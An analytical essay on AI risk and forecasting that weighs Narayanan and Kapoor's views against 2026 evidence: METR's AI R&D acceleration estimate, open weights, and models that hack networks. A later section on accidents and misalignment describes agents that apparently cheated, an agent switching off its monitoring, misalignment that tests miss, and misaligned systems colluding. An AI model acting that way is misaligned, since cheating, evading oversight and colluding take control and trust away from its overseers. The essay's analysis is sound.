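Recursive self-improvement means AI does research that leads to better AI, which then does better research. The most direct evidence that this has begun comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, where they interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

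The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared the growth rate of scores since October 2025 with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analyzing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
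| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, and 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR guessed AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's rate of progress rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and without AI the company would still be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the change, and they found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

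Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, where the critics already accept that progress is rapid.

One objection is that Anthropic may simply have got the same one-time boost from reasoning models that OpenAI got earlier. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, that OpenAI's rate of progress doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025. A one-time boost would fit METR's lower figure for all developers. But Anthropic released a reasoning model in February 2025, so this explanation works only if the company scaled up the new training months later.

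Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that METR gave too little weight to the computing power that researchers use for experiments. He uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

progress in methods ∝ labor^0.55 × computing power^0.45

For progress in methods to speed up 2.5 times, research labor would have to become about 5.3 times as productive if computing power stayed on its old path. If Anthropic instead gave its researchers three times as much computing power as they would otherwise have had, labor would only have to become about 2.2 times as productive. Tadepalli estimates that AI's share of the acceleration then falls below half. But he also thinks Anthropic had reason to buy the extra computing power because AI had made its researchers faster, so it is less clear how much of the acceleration to attribute to AI.

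*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) draws a much stronger conclusion from the same report. Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She reasons that better methods are only one source of better models, so methods must be improving two to three times as fast. If labor and computing power contribute equally, labor has to grow by the square of that, or fourfold to ninefold. She raises her rough estimate to tenfold because easy ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain from its internal models, but people often misjudge how much AI speeds them up.

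The two estimates have very different implications for the gap in open-ended work. Let f be the share of a researcher's work that AI can't help with, and s the speed-up on everything else. Then

overall speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

| Share AI can't help with | Speed-up if the rest goes 10 times faster | Speed-up if the rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 20% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
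| 10% | 5.3 times | 10 times |

If AI has made Anthropic's researchers ten times as productive, at most a tenth of their work can be beyond its help, and the open-ended part does little to slow progress. If it has doubled their productivity, half of their work could still depend on human judgment. Both possibilities are consistent with a doubling in the pace of progress, so METR's headline figure doesn't settle the dispute.

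The formula assumes that the need for judgment stays the same, but a laboratory might run a hundred cheap experiments instead of carefully designing one good one. Kirgis and colleagues similarly acknowledge that they don't know how much frontier AI development depends on open-ended research, and that self-improvement may not need the skills they tested.

### How their position moved

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote little about self-improvement because they didn't think it would lead to superintelligence. The Asterisk essay quotes their reasoning that better technical design couldn't overcome the external obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems.

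Recursive self-improvement had become one of Narayanan's main subjects by July 2026. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul, he argued that the normal-technology framework is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He said people should take that possibility seriously but that he wasn't very worried about it, since no milestone in a lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. He ended with the idea of "co-superintelligence", in which people and AI together do what neither could alone. This fits his earlier argument that AI should be compared with people who have tools, and it gives "superintelligence", a word he had called incoherent, a meaning he can accept.

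The keynote is more honest for including the qualification, but the qualification also makes the framework harder to refute. If a discontinuity comes, a defender can say the framework was correct until then. The failure condition in the Asterisk essay rules out that defense, so it should remain the test of the framework.

In November, STABL, Narayanan and Kapoor's new organization, put self-improvement first on its research agenda. Kapoor and colleagues explained that they take self-improvement seriously because their model of progress differs from the one behind most forecasts of it, and that they want early warning if they are wrong.

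### What would change Narayanan's mind?

In April 2025, Cotra asked Narayanan to imagine that outsiders could see everything happening inside the AI companies, and that they saw AI rapidly gaining authority in very broad areas, with systems leading teams, deciding what to buy and moving significant sums of money. Narayanan replied that this would be "really strong evidence that would substantially change my views" on much of what they had discussed.

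METR's visit to Anthropic is the closest anyone has come to that view from the inside. METR found that research was speeding up, which is part of what Cotra described, but its published findings don't show AI with that kind of authority. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI added that people still set its priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to deploy systems. On the public evidence, the condition has not been met, though it looks much less remote than it did in 2025.

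Cotra's strongest argument is that if companies use AI mainly to build better AI, its abilities could grow enormously before the outside world has any practice in dealing with them. This wouldn't require AI to spread through the economy, so slow adoption by institutions such as hospitals and courts would hardly delay it. In Cotra and Narayanan, she said that she and Narayanan were asking different questions. It may take decades to automate the last job, because the most cautious industries will hold out, but she wanted to know where the first explosive consequences would appear.

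Narayanan answered that much of the learning has to happen through deployment and predicted that the effect on the rest of the world would be gradual "no matter what happens inside AI companies". He also supported transparency rules that would reveal whether Cotra's scenario was happening.

He is right that the companies haven't held back their products to concentrate on research. They sell new models within months, and more than a billion people use them. But Anthropic restricts the use of its best public model for frontier AI research, the field Cotra was worried about, while its own staff use internal models for that work. METR found no obvious bottleneck ahead, which also counts against a speed limit in AI research, at least for the next year.

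AI research can speed up without becoming explosive. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two questions that people often merge, which are how soon AI will be able to do all AI research and whether progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. METR's report led him to expect the first much earlier, but he changed his mind only moderately on the second. A doubling of research speed rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would stop AI from helping much, but the shortage could still become serious later.

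It is therefore too early to judge Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that self-improvement won't lead to superintelligence. Their reason for it has weakened, because they expected external obstacles to matter most, and Anthropic appears to have doubled its pace without running into them. The best-supported obstacle is now an internal one, the models' poor judgment on open-ended research, and better technical design might remove that kind of obstacle.

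## Did they underrate the dangers of generative AI?

In most of their writing about AI's dangers, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people fear the wrong harms or try to prevent harms in the wrong place. They developed this view over about three years, starting with their reply to an open letter.

### The letter that asked for a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. More than 1,000 people signed the letter. AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* agreed that misinformation, work and safety were among the main concerns. But it argued that in each case the letter focused on a speculative danger instead of one that was already hurting people.

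Narayanan and Kapoor worried less about propaganda than about people trusting wrong answers. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41. They also warned that attackers could hack AI assistants and make them leak personal data or shut down other systems. A pause on bigger models wouldn't fix this weakness, because existing models already had it.

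They also thought the letter treated AI too much like nuclear weapons. Language models were far cheaper to build, many people knew how to build them, and one about as capable as GPT-3 could already run on a 2020 laptop. They preferred product-safety and consumer-protection rules for each application. Two months later, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology.

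The security warning has held up well, since prompt injection is still a problem for AI agents. The division between real and speculative harms has held up less well. In 2023, an AI that could break into a company's network by itself counted as a speculative harm, but by December 2026 a government institute had seen one do it repeatedly in a simulation.

### When is an email dangerous?

They explained their view of misuse most fully in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology in March 2024. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a polite email reminding a colleague of a deadline and asking them to open the attached file. Office workers often send such emails. If the attachment is malicious, the email is part of an attack, but the chatbot never sees the attachment. To be sure of never helping with such an attack, it would have to refuse to write emails at all.

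A model often can't identify a harmful request, because the harm depends on things outside the conversation. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the main defenses should be placed where attacks arrive, such as in an email scanner that inspects attachments.

They allowed a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They originally included sexual images made without consent, but corrected the essay after a reader pointed out that a model can't detect whether the person consented. They added that refusing to make any nudes can still be a sensible tradeoff, because people need them less than they need emails. They also said their argument applied less strongly to accidents.

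Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that it sometimes makes sense to put safety measures in the model itself. The disagreement is smaller than the two titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor had said that training models to behave well was still useful.

AI agents change the argument more than this exchange did. A chatbot writing one email has very little information about the plan, but an agent carrying out a whole attack has information about the target, the tools and the goal. The agent may still lack information about whether the network's owner has hired someone to test it. Anthropic now provides some of this context by checking who its users are. Since October 2026, qualifying security professionals have been able to apply for three levels of access with fewer blocked requests.

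The essay's advice on testing looks even better. It said that experts who attack AI systems to find weaknesses should aim to give early warning of what real attackers will soon be able to do, such as automating a complex cyberattack from start to finish. It also recommended that outsiders lead this work, because a company gains little from discovering that its product would make an effective weapon. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, now does similar testing.

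### Open-weight models and a moving baseline

Some developers publish a model's parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Narayanan and Kapoor asked how much such a release adds to the dangers that already exist:

marginal risk = risk with the new model − risk from existing models and other tools

Estimates of marginal risk also have to account for existing defenses. With a large group of researchers, they judged this risk to be low for automatically finding software flaws and substantial for non-consensual sexual images.

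This is a sensible test for one release, but it can miss gradual growth. If each new open model makes attacks 10% more damaging than the last, no single release looks alarming, but after ten releases attacks are 2.6 times as damaging. Comparing every model with a fixed starting point would avoid this problem.

The 2024 judgment on software flaws applied to the models of the time. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two leading open models of 2026, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Safeguards barely hindered the tests, and developers cannot withdraw a model's weights once they have released them.

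If the gap stays the same, an open model as good at hacking as November 2026's GPT-6.2 Astra would arrive between March and June 2027. AISI cautions that open models may not match the latest jumps so quickly. An open model that did would greatly expand what criminals can do now, unless defenses had improved by then.

### Probabilities nobody can check

People who want strict limits on AI often cite estimates of the chance that it will cause human extinction. In July 2024, AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argued that governments should ignore these estimates. A forecaster can justify a probability from past cases, as car insurers do, or from a reliable theory. Scientists use both to estimate the risk from asteroids, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics of large ones. Extinction caused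 by AI has no past cases and no such theory, so the essay concluded that the estimates are guesses.

The guesses also vary enormously. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which participants tried to persuade one another. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Lower quarter | Median | Upper quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
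| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

A good track record doesn't show whom to believe. Suppose one forecaster always knows the true probability of an event. A second knows it too but never gives an answer below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten thousand times over. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the second forecaster's average penalty on the Brier score is

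∫₀^0.01 (0.01 − q)² dq = 0.01³ / 3 ≈ 0.0000003

Narayanan and Kapoor calculated that each forecaster would have to make roughly a trillion forecasts before anyone could tell a difference that small from luck.

This is a strong argument against treating 3% as a measurement, but it doesn't show that the danger is small. A reader objected that uncertainty means the risk could be higher as well as lower. The essay said that restricting AI development was "likely to increase x-risk", which is hard to reconcile with the view that nobody can estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor also listed reasons why forecasters might exaggerate the risk, such as the influence of a community that shares the fear. But forecasters have underestimated progress on several well-known AI benchmarks.

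Their main defense is that people who want to restrict others' freedom should carry the burden of proof. This political principle is reasonable, but it only determines who has to justify a policy. They wanted policies that would help even if the risk was negligible, and the same reader asked whether policies shouldn't also help if the risk was high.

### Resilience or nonproliferation?

Nonproliferation means preventing dangerous people from obtaining powerful models. Resilience means strengthening society so that it can withstand and recover from attacks, whoever carries them out. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, and they defended it in their May 2026 reply to Derek Thompson. Thompson thought AI's unpredictable new abilities could justify "extraordinary" government action, such as stopping companies from selling models that are too dangerous. He hadn't defined "extraordinary", so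 Kapoor and Narayanan proposed three marks:

- The measure is precautionary. It responds to harm that people expect, without evidence that the harm is occurring.
- It restricts people who aren't directly responsible, such as a company whose product criminals might misuse.
- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration.

They think a measure needs a stronger justification the more of these marks it has. An act of Congress requiring a license for every powerful model would have the first two marks but not the third.

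These features don't separate the two approaches as neatly as Kapoor and Narayanan might like. One of their resilience proposals, better screening of synthetic biology orders, is also precautionary and burdens companies that have done nothing wrong. But screening is much less burdensome than a ban on models, and it acts closer to the point where an attack could be stopped.

Their practical objection to nonproliferation is that it won't last. Nuclear controls work, to the extent that they do, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent, and they thought controls could delay the spread of an ability by a few months at most. AISI's measurements broadly support that estimate. To delay it longer, governments would have to restrict open models and then perhaps the research itself.

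They also pointed out that software tools had been "superhuman" at finding flaws for years. Anyone could download these tools, and defenders benefited because they used them too. In the 1990s the American government tried to restrict encryption because it feared encryption would help criminals. It later gave up, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that their economic argument relies on organizations being slow to adopt AI, and that attackers don't have to wait for any organization to adopt it. Cotra had made much the same point to Narayanan a year earlier. The concession weakens the case for resilience more than they acknowledged, because most defenders are organizations. Hospitals that take years to put AI to good use may also take years to defend themselves against attackers who use it.

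### Was cybersecurity "in a pretty good place"?

In April 2025 Narayanan told Cotra that he thought the world was terribly prepared for pandemics, but said of cybersecurity, "I think we're in a pretty good place there". If the balance shifted towards attackers as models improved, he said, "maybe we should consider where to apply the brakes". He saw no evidence of such a shift in any field at the time.

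A year later Anthropic decided that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access to eleven large partners and more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software, with up to $100 million in free use. One of the independent developers who supported the decision was Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

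Calling a product dangerously powerful also advertises it, so an outside review of the company's claims was useful. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks and found that Mythos was roughly seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, with a 90% range of three to 13 months. Its advantage in finding flaws was less clear. Twenty-one organizations recorded 262% more serious flaws in May than their 2025 baseline, but spending on finding them had also risen sharply. Mythos found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program. Epoch AI concluded that if such abilities became widely available, organizations would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

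In December, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described a simulated company network whose design had passed a security review and which had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all 11 attempts that it completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

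Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) cautions that AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The model's 12 successes in 12 attempts are still convincing evidence of what it can do on that network, since a model that succeeded 78% of the time would have only a 5% chance of succeeding all 12 times. They are weaker evidence of what it could do on other networks.

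Tests by Irregular, a security company, used real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports large gains but no mastery:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

### Did defenders gain as much?

Some defenders gained a lot. Mozilla used Mythos to fix 271 flaws in one release of its Firefox browser. Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand*, which is marketing material, quotes Firefox's technology chief, Bobby Holley, saying that defenders can finally win "decisively".

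Volunteers who maintain free software had a harder time. Anthropic wrote in its May update (2026), also titled *Project Glasswing*, that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. It had reported 530 to the maintainers of free software, who had fixed only 75. Some fixes were probably still in progress, and Anthropic may have missed others. But several maintainers said they were overloaded, and some asked the company to slow down.

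AI can make both attackers and defenders faster and still leave people less safe. Suppose a defender finds a flaw and needs 60 days to get a fix to users, while an attacker would need 90 days to find it, so the fix arrives first. If AI cuts the defender's time to 40 days and the attacker's to 20, users are exposed for 20 days. AI may speed up fixing flaws less than finding them, because fixes depend on people testing and installing updates.

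Narayanan's claim was defensible in April 2025 but held up poorly over the next 20 months. By May 2026, he and Kapoor were writing that schools, hospitals and power grids would be "at real risk", and said they "don't think the AI transition will be smooth by default".

It is less clear whether the balance has shifted towards attackers, which was his condition for considering the brakes. He had asked for regular contests between automated attackers and defenders, like the one the American defense research agency DARPA ran until 2016. AISI's network had no active defenders, and a count of fixed flaws includes no attackers, so neither can measure the balance. It is too early to judge that part of his statement, although the evidence is much more worrying than when he made it.

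### Accidents and misalignment

Accidents, which require no intent to harm, are another test of the critics' view that risk lies in deployment. In an early run of Google's operating-system experiment, the agents appeared to cheat, so the team added measures against cheating and ran the task again. This remedy fits that view because it changed the setup around the model.

An agent's tools also matter. A model in an ordinary chat window can't delete a company's files, but the same model can if someone gives it access to them.

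A tendency to get around oversight would fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view less well. An agent that took a routine instruction as permission to switch off its monitoring system would be disabling the kind of outside defense they recommend. If a model tends to weaken such defenses, it can do so in every deployment, so training the model differently has to be part of the answer.

Narayanan and Kapoor had acknowledged this danger in *Asterisk* in November 2025, where they and the *AI 2027* authors agreed that alignment, or training AI to act according to people's values and expectations, was unsolved. Both groups expected AI to remain misaligned, often in ways that tests wouldn't detect. They advised people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and to keep AI from controlling critical systems on its own. But the *AI 2027* authors expect outside controls to fail as AI becomes superhuman,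 while Narayanan and Kapoor think such controls will keep helping.

### The case that resilience comes too late

Cotra pressed Narayanan on the possibility that the first good test would show AI can already help high-school students make smallpox. Narayanan preferred to tighten checks on materials and buyers, but agreed that "some version of a pause" could be justified if the evidence was compelling and a pause would keep the ability from attackers. A pause wouldn't do that if open models were nearly as capable. Cotra answered that people might then wish they had restricted open models two years earlier.

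She had found a real weakness in Narayanan's position, because he would accept a pause only where it could work but opposed the earlier restriction that might make it work. He replied that governments would quickly lose legitimacy if they restricted people's freedom because of speculative risks. He also thought such restrictions make the world more fragile, because society can build an "immune system" if weak models spread first, but will have had no practice if controls hold until models are very strong and then fail.

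In 2026 a limited form of nonproliferation served resilience, when Anthropic restricted Mythos and used the time to help defenders. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that short delays can help in this way. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, recommended that governments treat Mythos and the trend behind it as an urgent national security risk. After AISI's December result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their resilience immediately, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

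The objection is much stronger for extinction. An expert who answered a survey by Imagining the Digital Future, a research center at Elon University, expected AI to surpass people in every respect within about five years and thought extinction could well follow. On that view, resilience wouldn't help, because a society can't learn from a disaster that kills everyone. Cotra added that powerful misaligned systems might cooperate, so people couldn't count on some AI systems to guard against the others.

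Narayanan's answer depends on danger growing gradually enough for people to notice. Steady progress can look like a sudden jump, because small errors add up over a long attack. AISI's result, in which success went from never to every time between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, therefore looks like a counterexample but may not be one. In an earlier 32-step AISI simulation, raising a model's success rate on each step from 90% to 99% would raise its chance of completing all of them from about 3% to about 72%. Someone who measured success on the individual steps would have expected the jump.

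This supports Narayanan's remark that if no early warning comes, the most likely reason is that people weren't measuring the right things. Researchers know roughly what steps a cyberattack involves, but nobody has a comparable list of steps for losing control of AI, so he has much less reason to expect a warning of that.
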